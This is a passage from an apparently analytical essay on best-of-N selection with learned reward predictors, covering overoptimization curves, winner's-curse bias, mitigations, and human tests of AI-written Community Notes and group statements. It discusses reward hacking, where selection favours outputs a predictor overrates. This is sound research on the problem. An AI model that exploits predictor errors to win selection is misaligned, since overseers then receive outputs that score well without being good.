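With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84 for 16 candidates and 3.62 for 100. Many papers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. It overstates the divergence when a model writes the same text more than once. If a model can write only two texts and they are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates it writes.

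Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to chart the rise and fall of real quality. Human ratings for so many texts would have been expensive, so a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller predictors on the gold model's choices between pairs of texts, selected texts with those predictors, and had the gold model score the winners. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

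R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from selecting too hard. The researchers chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 texts, and it then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger predictors and more training data gave better results, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

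The curve is quite flat around its peak. If the peak were at 100 candidates, 16 candidates would already give about 92% of the maximum gain, and so would 1,000. The gain would disappear only at about five million. On this curve, a designer who is unsure where the peak is loses little by choosing a small pool. But α and β depend on the predictor and the task, and nobody has estimated them for fact-checking notes or group statements. The gold model also had the same basic architecture as the predictors, so it may have shared some of their errors, which would make the measured damage smaller than the damage people would have found.

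### How common the decline is

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the worst case. A given draft is at most N times as likely to win a pool of N as to come up in a single draw, so the predictor's average squared error on winners can be at most N times its average on ordinary drafts. The typical error can therefore grow by a factor of up to √N, which is 4 for 16 candidates and 10 for 100. The researchers prove that some tasks come close to this limit, and that the winner gets worse on those tasks as N grows. The worst case is a poor guide to the typical case, though. In the normal example above, the winner of a pool of 100 was overrated by only 1.77 times the error's standard deviation.

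Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that real quality can change direction at most once as N, the number of candidates, grows. Gui and colleagues more cautiously allow as many turns as there are in the relationship between predicted score and real quality, and they are right. Suppose that real quality is low for the bottom half of predicted scores, high from there to the 90th percentile, low from there to the 99.9th, and high above that. As N grows, the real quality of the top-scoring candidate rises at first, falls until N is about 44, and then rises again, so a designer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it would keep falling.

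Declines seem to depend heavily on the predictor and the task. Gui and colleagues tested 13 trained predictors on five tasks with checkable answers, using pools of up to 32. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers with the top eighth of predicted scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the predictors in those six had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem. A change in the predictor's input could also cause it. On a set of maths problems, one predictor's best pool size dropped from 64 to 4 when it received the answers without the questions, and accuracy had fallen by six percentage points at a pool size of 256. The same predictor did much better when the question was masked instead of removed, so the missing question can't fully explain the decline, and the changed format may have contributed.

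*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found a larger decline with a small Llama model and a weaker predictor. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing from a larger pool of possible robot actions also favours overrated ones.

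These results suggest that a decline is possible in a bridging search but not certain. The Community Notes predictor learned from notes written by people but scores notes written by a language model, and this change in input could make its highest scores unreliable.

### Overestimating the less satisfied camp

A rule that scores each draft by its least satisfied group uses the lowest of the groups' predicted approvals. With two groups, this score tends to be too low for an ordinary draft, because an underestimate for either group can pull it down. But the top-scoring draft of 100 needs high predictions for both groups, and usually gets them partly because the predictor overestimates both. If every draft has the same true approval in both groups, the winner's score is too high by about 1.4 standard deviations of the prediction error for one group.

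The overestimate rises to 2.5 if one camp is always harder to please, because the lowest prediction is then always the one for that camp. This may happen with a politician's supporters when a note corrects that politician. Under a rule that averages the two camps, the overestimate would be 1.8, because independent errors partly cancel. Dissenters are also harder to predict than other raters, so the errors may be larger for the camp that the lowest-prediction rule is meant to protect.

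A small simulated jury adds sampling noise. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a candidate's score is the average rating from a jury of 100. Chance then moves each score by about 0.4/√100 = 0.04. Among 100 equally good candidates, the highest score will be about 2.51 × 0.04 = 0.10 too high. If every note in the pool had a true score of 0.30, the winner would typically score 0.40, the Community Notes threshold for display.

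If the notes' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.04, the winner's predicted lead over the average note is 0.14 and its real lead is 0.07. A jury of 1,000 would reduce the predicted lead to 0.11 but raise the real lead to 0.10. A better search can therefore produce a winner with a lower predicted score, so the predicted score is a bad measure of whether a change to the method has helped.

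The noise is worse for a minority. If 20 of the 100 jurors belong to the smaller camp, chance moves that camp's average rating by about 0.09. A rule that uses the camp's approval to choose among 100 equally good candidates will overestimate that approval by about 0.22, so a note the camp would really rate 0.30 on average would appear to get 0.52.

Requiring the winner to pass a threshold adds to the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates the effect for a candidate whose true score is one standard deviation of the noise below the threshold. If it passes anyway, its measured score is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. For example, with a threshold of 0.40 and a noise standard deviation of 0.04, a note with a true score of 0.36 would pass only if the jury overrated it by at least 0.04, and the notes that passed this way would score about 0.42 on average.

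De and colleagues' method was open to several of these problems, since they drew a fresh jury for each of 100 candidates and tested only posts whose winner had a predicted score above 0.4. They do not give the size of the jury, so we can't calculate how much noise there was. The average score from people's ratings was 0.32, lower than any of the winners' predicted scores, but differences between the survey participants and Community Notes raters could also explain the gap.

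### Ways to limit the damage

Jury noise is the easiest part to fix. The program can use each juror's expected rating, give every candidate the same jury so that none wins by drawing a more favourable one, and make the jury larger, which takes little compute with a small network. It can also choose the winner with one jury and score it again with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, found that choosing on one sample and estimating on another brought the bias close to zero. However, a second jury that uses the same predictor will repeat its mistakes. In the example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, splitting the sample made no difference because the model was wrong.

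A second predictor helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. If a designer averages two predictors with independent errors, each as accurate as the one in the normal example, the winner of a pool of 100 has real approval of 2.05 instead of 1.77. A single predictor would need more than 300 candidates to do as well. Two networks trained on the same Community Notes ratings would probably share many errors, so a language model that reads raters' written opinions might be a more useful second predictor.

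One can also cap the number of candidates. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of texts with both predicted and true scores to calculate when adding candidates stops helping. Gui and colleagues choose a cap using half of their data and check it on the other half. Their cap improved accuracy over always using 32 candidates by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with unreliable high scores, but by less than one point across all 65. Both methods need true scores, which for a bridging search means ratings by people from both camps.

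*Soft best-of-N selection* keeps the large pool but draws the winner at random, with a probability proportional to exp(λs), where s is the predicted score and λ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With λ = 20, three candidates scoring 0.50, 0.48 and 0.30 have chances of 59%, 40% and 1%. Drawing at random makes sense when the gap between the top two is smaller than the predictor's error. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method, and Khalaf and colleagues found that it helped in simulations when they could tune λ against the true score. In the robot study, which used 75 candidates, the improvement was modest, and no single setting worked best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. A random draw may also be hard to defend in a public consultation, because running it again could produce a different statement.

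The more cautious option is to distrust scores for unusual texts. Huang and colleagues sample from candidates that score above a cut-off, using a method that limits how far the result can move from ordinary drafts. They prove that the method's guaranteed quality doesn't decline as the pool grows. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each candidate's score. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the predictor's internal representation of a text. The penalty is proportional to the network's error, which tends to be large for unusual texts. On the school maths problems, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%.

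On the harder reasoning tasks, though, accuracy with 512 candidates was 11.0% with the penalised score and 22.1% with the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer and ignores the predictor. This difference is stronger evidence that the predictor was poor than that caution helps. In a search for common ground, such a penalty could also exclude an original compromise because it is unlike the other drafts.

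### Larger pools of group statements

Blair and Larson varied the number of candidate group statements, but only language models judged the results. The table gives egalitarian perplexity, where lower is better. Gemma again wrote the statements and guided best-of-N selection, while Llama only scored them.

| Candidates | Best-of-N (Gemma) | Best-of-N (Llama) | Habermas procedure (Gemma) | Habermas procedure (Llama) |
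|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 | 15.54 | 12.20 |
| 3 | 11.99 | 9.14 | 19.14 | 13.69 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 17.38 | 11.73 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 | 19.61 | 13.37 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 15.55 | 12.82 |

Best-of-N gained little after 20 candidates. The slight worsening in Gemma's score at 50 must be chance, since selecting on that score from a larger pool can't make it worse on average. Gemma's and Llama's scores both improved a lot between one candidate and five. Between five and 50, Gemma's score improved by another 2.32 and Llama's by only 0.09. This looks like early overoptimization, when the score used for selection keeps improving and an outside score no longer does. But GPT-4.1 ranked the best of 50 well above the best of five, so the extra candidates may have improved the statements in a way that perplexity doesn't measure.

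The prompted version of the Habermas Machine did not clearly improve with more candidates on either model's score. This version doesn't select for low perplexity, so a larger pool could still have produced statements that people would prefer.

None of this evidence shows how human approval across groups changes as the pool grows. Bakker and colleagues searched 16 candidates and De and colleagues searched 100, but neither team tested how people responded to winning statements from pools of different sizes. The best number of candidates for a real bridging search is therefore still unknown.

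An experiment to find it would not need separate searches for each pool size. Researchers could write 100 candidates for each of 50 disputed posts, rank them with one large simulated jury, and have people from both camps rate them without knowing the ranks. None of these people's ratings should have gone into training the predictor. The results for smaller pools then follow from a formula that Gui and colleagues use. If N candidates are drawn at random from K, the one ranked j-th from the bottom wins with probability

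C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a random 16 of the 100, for example, the top-ranked candidate wins 16% of the time and the second-ranked about 14%. Weighting people's ratings by these probabilities gives the winner's expected approval for every N from 1 to 100.

With 20 raters from each camp for every candidate, this would take 200,000 ratings. Rating only the top ten candidates on each post and a random ten of the rest would cut that to 40,000. Each of the random ten would then represent nine candidates. The researchers should plot each camp's approval separately against the predicted score, because a combined average could keep rising while approval in the less satisfied camp fell.

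## Testing the chosen statement on people

A high score is only a prediction that people will approve of a statement, so an experiment is needed to find out whether they do. The conclusions it supports depend on who judges the statement and what they compare it with.

The raters should be new, because a predictor may have learned the tastes of the people in its training data. The posts or questions should be new too. If strangers will read the text, the raters should come from both sides of the dispute, and the researchers should report each side's results separately. If half the raters lean left and half lean right, a note chosen 75% of the time overall may have been chosen 75% of the time by each side, or always by one side and half the time by the other. Raters should choose between two texts shown in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. A direct choice is more sensitive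 than separate ratings, since two decent notes may both get the top mark on a three-point scale.

The comparison text matters most. A selected note might beat a volunteer's note because the language model writes more clearly, because it drew on several notes instead of one, or because the search kept the best of 100 drafts. A random draft from the same candidate pool has the same writer and source material, so comparing the selected note with it measures only what selection adds. The selected note will probably win by less against a random draft, and smaller leads take more data to detect. An experiment needs about 200 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and about 800 for a win rate of 55%.

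### Against the best volunteer note

De and colleagues tested their notes on 42 US adults from an online survey panel, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a set of 100. Each post came with the search's winning note and the best volunteer-written note, unlabelled and in random order. Participants rated each note's helpfulness, graded its sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone, and chose the more helpful of the two. This produced 504 choices and 1,008 ratings, about five per note.

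Participants chose the search's note over the volunteers' note 75.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 79%. On a scale from 0 to 1, their helpfulness ratings averaged 0.76 for the search's notes and 0.58 for the volunteers' notes. Even when participants had rated both notes "helpful", they chose the search's note 68.9% of the time. The search's notes also got better grades on all five qualities, with the largest differences in context and sources.

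For each post, the researchers took the highest-scoring volunteer note one hour after the third note appeared, when few people may have rated it and better notes could still arrive. They skipped posts where a note had already earned helpful status, which makes the test realistic because X wouldn't need a combined note there. The results therefore show that the search improves on volunteers' notes where none has yet succeeded, but not that it writes better notes than volunteers in general.

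The researchers also kept only posts where the simulated jury scored the search's note above 0.40 and above the volunteer note. They do not report how many posts failed this test. A program running on X could apply the same test and submit nothing for the posts that fail, so the 75.2% is relevant to the notes it would submit, but it is probably too high for posts in general.

Some of the lead may come from length and from the survey's design. In the medical-debt example, the search's note has 35 words and two links, while the first volunteer note has 27 words and one link. De and colleagues do not adjust for length. The survey also opened with advice on what makes a note effective, and participants graded both notes on similar qualities before choosing between them. The prompt for the candidate notes asked for many of these qualities, so the survey reminded participants of the standards the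 search's notes were written to meet.

De and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people from the left and the right but do not report how often each side chose the search's note. With about 250 choices from each side, they could have estimated both rates to within five or six percentage points.

### Against a random draft

In a follow-up experiment, De and colleagues compared the statement their search selected with a randomly chosen draft by the same model. They picked 40 posts at random and recruited 20 people, again split evenly between left and right. Each person judged 20 posts, which gave ten choices per post and 400 in all. Participants chose the selected statement 61.5% of the time, with an interval of 57% to 66%.

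Nobody compared random drafts with the volunteer notes, but the two experiments allow a rough estimate. The search's note beat the volunteer note at odds of 3.0 to 1 and the random draft at odds of 1.6 to 1. In the formula for pairwise preferences that Bakker and colleagues used to train their predictor, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A random draft should therefore beat the volunteer note at odds of 3.0 divided by 1.6, or about 1.9 to 1, which is 65% of the time. On this estimate, merging the notes once with a language model raises the win rate against the volunteer note from 50% to 65%, and choosing the best of 100 drafts raises it to 75%.

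The jury may have contributed less than those ten points suggest. The random drafts apparently did not have to pass the filters for bad links and slanted wording, because De and colleagues took those drafts from the writing stage and treat the filters as part of the scoring stage. The filters rejected roughly 8% to 12% of drafts. If participants had turned down every draft that would have failed the filters, the winner would have needed to beat the remaining drafts only 56% to 58% of the time to reach 61.5% overall. Participants probably missed some of the faults, since a shortened link is easy to overlook, so the win rate attributable to the jury alone probably lies between those figures and 61.5%.

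A random draft is also a weaker baseline than a good single draft. With three volunteer notes, nine of the fifteen possible prompts leave out at least one note, while someone who wanted only one draft would normally give the model all three. Leaving out a bad note sometimes helps, but a comparison with a draft based on every note would have better tested whether the search is worth running.

In roughly a quarter of the follow-up's comparisons, the winner and the random draft used the same set of volunteer notes, so only the wording and emphasis differed. Participants chose the winner 59.1% of the time in these cases and 62.4% of the time in the others. De and colleagues conclude that the jury is good at choosing both the source notes and the wording, but the evidence on wording is weak because the interval for the 59.1% figure runs from 50% to 68%.

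The 400 choices came from only 20 people, so the overall result is less certain than if 400 people had made one choice each. When the researchers allowed for differences between participants and between posts, the estimate was 63%, still clearly above chance. The jury seems to help, but the size of the gain could easily differ with another 20 people.

### Group statements with and without selection

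When a search produces a statement for a small group, the people who judge the statement are the same people whose opinions the search used. The predictor can still be trained only on other people's ratings. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, so none of those who judged the final system had supplied ratings to train it.

The main evaluation involved 530 people in groups of five. For each question, the members rated their agreement with two statements from each of four methods, in random order. The simplest method prompted Chinchilla with instructions alone, and the next added three worked examples. The third took the first draft from the fine-tuned model. The fourth had the same model write 16 drafts and kept the one with the highest average predicted agreement. Comparing the last two methods isolates the effect of selection, because a single draft is equivalent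 to one picked at random from the 16.

The table shows what each step added, estimated with a regression that accounted for differences between participants and questions. The last column gives the coefficients as changes in the odds of stronger agreement.

| Step | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding worked examples to the prompt | 0.05 | 0.06 | +5% |
| Fine-tuning on highly rated statements | 0.40 | 0.055 | +49% |
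| Selecting the best of 16 drafts | 0.12 | 0.047 | +13% |

Selection had a real effect, but the effect of fine-tuning was more than three times as large. A coefficient of 0.12 roughly means winning 52% or 53% of direct comparisons, well below the 61.5% for fact-checking notes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this gap. Bakker and colleagues had a smaller pool and far less training data for the predictor, and about half of their questions did not divide the group, so there was less disagreement for selection to address. Their unselected draft was also strong because it came from a model trained on statements that people had rated highly.

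Selection may also have improved the writing more than it improved the compromise. The selected statements received more top ratings for both quality and agreement, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred them. The gains in agreement were clearest at the top of the scale. This suggests that the method often turned mild agreement into strong agreement, which is useful but easier than winning over an opponent.

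Dissenters did benefit, though. The selected statements also scored higher than all three alternatives when the researchers compared only the lowest agreement rating in each group. None of these experiments reports results by side, but this comparison comes closest.

Bakker and colleagues report that when group members began on opposite sides of a question, everyone at least somewhat agreed with a selected statement in 40.8% of rounds (interval 35.4% to 46.2%). Each round included two selected statements, so this may be the share of rounds in which at least one of them won everyone's agreement. The main paper does not give the same figure for unselected drafts, so the 40.8% measures the whole method and does not show how much selection contributed. Unanimity was also easier to reach than it sounds, because the group had been divided over a blunt yes-or-no position, while a written statement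 can add conditions or avoid the hardest part of the question.

Bakker and colleagues separately compared the selected statements with human writing. Each member of a four-person group rated three selected statements and the other three members' written opinions. Members rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics absent from training. But they had written the opinions to explain their own views and had no reason to make them acceptable to everyone else.

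The abortion study by Fish and colleagues also used new raters, but its small gain over a single prompt is the combined effect of the clustering and the scoring. The newer searches by Blair and Larson and by Boehmer and colleagues used only language models as judges, so they provide little evidence of how much people would gain.

### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine against a better human opponent, someone whose job was to write a statement the group would accept. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they did receive training, although the explainer *Habermas Machine* wrongly describes them as untrained. They could also earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other five members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's,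 and neither the mediator nor the machine could revise after criticism.

Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

Some of this lead came from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had revised the mediators' instructions over several pilot tests to get longer statements. Longer statements did better in the rankings and on both rating scales. Tessler and colleagues report that the lead in agreement ratings remained after adjusting for length, but they do not say the same of the 56% preference.

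The researchers also asked 155 people from outside the groups to judge the statements. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Clearer writing would explain these results at least as well as greater skill at finding common ground.

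The experiment also can't show how much selection contributed to the machine's lead, because the machine's statement was chosen from 16 drafts and the mediator submitted only one. A team could test this by collecting several human drafts and using the rating predictor to choose among them. If people rated the chosen human draft as highly as the machine's statement, selection would account for most of the lead.

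Tessler and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. According to *Habermas Machine*, it compared the fine-tuned and untuned writers, each with and without a simulated election. In the session the explainer reproduces, group members ranked statements from all four versions side by side. This design is excellent for isolating the effect of selection because each group judges every version on the same question.

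The main article does not give win rates for the four versions and refers readers to its supplement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which several of the same researchers wrote in 2025, reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements, but it gives no figures either. In the 2022 results, by contrast, fine-tuning contributed more than selection. The later system used a different predictor, more training data and a ranked vote instead of an average, any of which might have made selection more effective. Without the win rates, readers cannot tell whether selection improved a lot or fine-tuning added less than before. The researchers have published their data, so others could work this out.

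### Predicted above 0.40, measured at 0.32

Besides measuring preferences, De and colleagues used the participants' ratings to calculate Community Notes scores. To estimate each participant's viewpoint, they had everyone rate ten more volunteer notes that had sharply divided Community Notes raters, all on posts about US politics. The search's notes averaged 0.32, and the volunteers' best notes averaged 0.24. The difference is statistically clear, but both averages are below 0.40, the threshold for display. The simulated jury had predicted a score above 0.40 for each of the search's notes.

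The gap is between 0.08 and about 0.28. De and colleagues do not report the average predicted score, but it must have been between 0.4 and about 0.6, the score a note gets when every juror finds it helpful.

Selection is one likely cause of the jury's 0.08 overestimate. The search kept the highest of 100 predictions for each post, and the researchers then dropped posts whose highest prediction was below 0.40. Both steps favour notes that the jury overrated. In the earlier test on volunteer notes, which involved no such selection, the jury's predictions were off by an average of 0.09 in either direction. With errors of that size, an overestimate of 0.08 after selection would be unsurprising.

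The survey participants may also have been harder to please than Community Notes contributors. General strictness should not matter much, because the formula estimates each participant's leniency and subtracts it. The correction is incomplete, though, because each estimate came from only about 22 ratings and regularization pulls it towards zero. It also cannot remove differences in what the two groups value in a note. If contributors care more about sources than survey participants do, a predictor trained on contributors will overestimate how highly participants rate well-sourced notes.

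With only five ratings per note, each score is unreliable, but random errors should mostly cancel in the average across 100 notes. Having so few ratings can still lower that average through the penalty on large note scores. The penalty has the most effect when a note's raters all lean the same way, which happens by chance more often with five raters than with fifty. It may not have applied to the jury's scores, since De and colleagues describe calculating them with an ordinary least-squares fit.

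The published averages suggest that this difference in calculation mattered. The same people rated both kinds of note, and they rated the search's notes 0.18 higher on average. Their leniency affects both averages equally, and their differences in viewpoint should roughly cancel in a balanced sample. The scores from the Community Notes formula should therefore also differ by about 0.18, but they differ by only 0.08.

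The researchers say they held the model's existing parameters fixed, so the volunteer notes' average of 0.24 is probably based on public ratings from X. Without any penalty, the search's notes would have scored 0.18 above that average, or 0.42. The penalties from the 2022 version of Community Notes can account for much of the drop from 0.42. If five raters come at random from two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, the expected score falls to about 0.34 when the penalty applies to every rating, or to 0.38 when it applies once per note.

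This calculation is rough, and Community Notes has changed since 2022, but it means the 0.32 is not clear evidence of overoptimization. It also doesn't show that the jury was accurate, because the average prediction may have been well above 0.42. If the true average were 0.42, many individual notes would probably stay hidden because that is so close to the threshold.

The paper's appendices do not separate these causes. They explain how the program combines the jury's ratings and compare predicted and actual scores for volunteer notes, but not for the search's own notes. De and colleagues could have learned more from data they already had. They had calculated predicted scores for the volunteer notes to screen the posts. If those predictions were also too high for the survey participants, the cause would probably be the participants or the calculation, because the jury had not picked those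 notes from a pool of 100. They could also have used each participant's estimated leniency and viewpoint to predict that person's ratings, then put the predicted and real ratings through the same formula. Any remaining gap between the two results would have to come from the predictor.

The best check would be to have participants rate random drafts on the same scale as the winners. The overestimate for winners minus the overestimate for random drafts would then be the amount due to selection. For the follow-up experiment, though, the researchers report only which of the two notes each person chose.

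### Paid raters and volunteers

De and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect survey would not fully predict what happens on X. They paid participants $15 an hour and told them which notes to rate, while contributors to Community Notes are unpaid and choose for themselves. Survey participants took a median of 25.5 minutes to judge 34 notes, or at most 45 seconds per note. In that time they also graded 24 of the notes on five qualities and chose between the two notes in each pair, which left little time to open links and check sources.

 

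People who choose to rate a note about President Biden probably care more about him than the average survey participant does. His strongest supporters may reject any correction, however tactful, so careful wording may achieve less on X than in the survey. But experienced contributors may check sources more thoroughly and give the search's notes more credit for them. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The simulated jury has the same weakness as the survey, because De and colleagues drew it from all raters rather than from those likely to rate a particular post. Close agreement between the jury and the survey would therefore not have shown that either could predict ratings on X.

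A field experiment could measure how selection changes approval among the people who rate notes. X already accepts notes from AI writers, so for each post a research team could toss a coin and submit either the search's winner or a random draft that had passed the same filters. Contributors would rate the notes without knowing which kind they were reading. Community Notes estimates where each rater's viewpoint falls on a spectrum, so the team could report approval separately for raters at each end.

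Group statements involve less guesswork because the people who judge a statement are the people it was written for. Tessler and colleagues repeated their procedure with 200 UK residents recruited to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These participants endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as the online panel had. However, the wording had no effect on their lives, and people may be less willing to accept a compromise that will decide their rent or retirement age.

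## What kind of statement the search selects

People preferred the selected statements in most of these tests, but we can't tell why from a win rate. They might approve of a text because it is longer, clearer, better sourced or vaguer. Researchers have mostly studied these properties by comparing winners with human writing, not with losing drafts from the same pool, so their results reflect the language model's ordinary style as well as the effect of selection.

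### Length and tone

The Habermas Machine's statements were about a fifth longer than the human mediators', although length didn't fully explain why people agreed with them more. The rating predictor learned from people's rankings, which favoured longer statements, so it probably scores longer drafts higher, which could influence what the search selects. Fact-checking notes are limited to 280 characters, so they have less room to grow.

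The outside raters also thought the machine's statements sounded less like one writer's opinion. The summary of Tessler and colleagues' article lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with these raters, but the detailed results show no reliable difference in how fair or polarising the raters found the statements.

In the fact-checking study, the winning notes also beat the best volunteer notes on sources, clarity and tone. Selection probably contributed little to the tone, because De and colleagues asked for neutral language in their prompt and a random draft would usually have been just as calm. Selection more likely improved the sources and context, because drafts based on different volunteer notes contain different links and facts.

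### Pleasant in general, or right for the group

In some trials, Bakker and colleagues silently left out some members' opinions. Those members' agreement with the statements was 0.47 points lower than the other members' (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), while the gap of 0.10 points in quality ratings could easily be chance (−0.05 to 0.25). The lower agreement suggests that the search wasn't just finding statements that almost anyone would like, since those should have pleased all members equally.

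Half a point is a modest effect, but the average includes many people who lost little by being left out. On about half of the questions the whole group was on the same side, and even in a divided group another member may have made the same point. The loss was probably larger for people whose views nobody else shared. Both the writing and the selection depend on members' opinions, so the test can't show which step tailored the statements to the group.

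### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues measured how close each group statement came to the two sides. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" for each question. Almost all the group statements (96%) fell somewhere between the group's most distant opinions. The researchers then modelled a statement's position as a mixture:

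statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions

The first statements gave the minority an average weight w of 0.29, and the statements revised after the critiques gave it 0.36. If the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's at −1, these weights put the statements at +0.42 and +0.28. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, so the first statements gave them a proportional share and the revised ones gave them more. The researchers think the first statements appealed to the majority, which led minority members to write critiques that moved the revised statements towards them.

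An average like this does not guarantee anything for any particular group. It would also be 0.29 if half of the statements gave the minority a weight of 0.58 and the other half gave it a weight of zero. This is why Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every deliberation.

The line is also a rough measure. The positions of people's written opinions on it explain only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed with the proposal. A statement can reach the middle by combining both sides' points or by taking no position. In the example, a statement at 0 that takes no position would give the minority a weight of 0.50, more than either of the real averages. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could therefore mean that the revised statements included more of the minority's arguments, or that they were more hedged.

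### Specific and empty statements

Suppose that five people discuss whether to raise the state pension age from 66 to 68, and the pool contains these two drafts:

- **Specific:** The pension age should rise to 68 by 2035, but people who have done 30 years of manual work should still get their pension at 66.
- **Empty:** Any change to the pension age should be fair and take people's circumstances into account.

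The five members rate the specific draft 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and all of them give the empty draft a 5. The specific draft has the higher mean (5.2 against 5), but the empty one has the higher product (3,125 against 2,352) and the higher minimum (5 against 2). A rule that protects the least satisfied member can therefore select a statement with no content.

Larger groups can make this worse. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that maximising endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Suppose each specific clause is unacceptable to 5% of people. The chance that nobody objects to a given clause is 77% in a group of five but only 0.6% in a group of 100, so a rule based only on the lowest rating would remove nearly every specific clause in the larger group. A rule based on the mean rating could keep such a clause, because about 5% of people object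 to it in a group of any size and its supporters' high ratings can offset their low ones.

All of this assumes that people give empty statements a comfortable 5. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness really helps. They measure a text's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it means in practice. Raters judge whether the text permits a concrete case. If a share x of their judgements are "yes", the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The text's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases. Here is how ten readers might judge three possible pension laws, with the disagreement in brackets:

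| Proposed law | Fits the specific draft | Fits the empty draft |
|---|---|---|
| 68, except for manual workers | 9 of 10 (0.36) | 5 of 10 (1.00) |
| 68 for everyone | 0 of 10 (0.00) | 6 of 10 (0.96) |
| 66 for everyone, as now | 0 of 10 (0.00) | 7 of 10 (0.84) |
| Ambiguity score | 0.12 | 0.93 |

Everyone could approve of the empty draft and still resume the original argument as soon as a minister proposed a law.

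Dong and colleagues scored hundreds of statements by having language models invent the cases and simulate 30 raters. They checked the method on 20 university speech policies, which ranged from a ban on true threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from real people. The method worked much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, so a single prompt may be a poor way to filter out vague drafts.

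The researchers then scored statements from four public consultations on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short proposals. One consultation was about Uber in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. Polis had sorted the voters into two camps, and a statement's bridging score was the lower of the two camps' approval rates. More ambiguous statements did not reliably get higher bridging scores in any consultation, and in the one on energy they tended to score slightly lower.

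They also scored 612 winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly for ambiguity. In groups that started out divided, more ambiguous winning statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreement changed little. If this pattern holds generally, a search with an accurate predictor should seldom choose an empty statement over a good specific one.

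These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The ambiguity scores are noisy enough to hide a modest benefit from vagueness. If ambiguity as measured by real people correlated at 0.3 with approval across camps, the simulated scores would correlate with approval at only about 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14. With 63 to 133 statements per consultation, chance could easily produce a correlation that size. Comparing the Habermas Machine's winners with each other also can't show whether they were vaguer than the drafts they beat. The published data include losing statements that the same groups ranked, so researchers could compare the winners with those.

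In another experiment, people did the searching themselves. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic workers. GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 interviewed Americans would support a policy, and the students could revise their policies repeatedly to raise the predicted support. Some students could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only the predicted levels of support.

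Both groups of students raised average predicted support from around 50% to between 70% and 75%. But the policies written by students who saw only the numbers scored lower on a quality rubric applied by Claude Opus 4.6 (0.35 versus 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.053). One of these students described adding neutral words to "mask the meaning" of the policy.

The quality gap came mainly from how often the policies acknowledged opposing views. Specificity was almost the same, at 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. Both groups were trying to maximise the score, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made their policies vaguer. It does suggest a predicted score can miss differences in quality. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed". If adding a real concession doesn't change the predicted score, a search based on that score can't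 favour drafts that include the concession.

### Leaving out the disputed point

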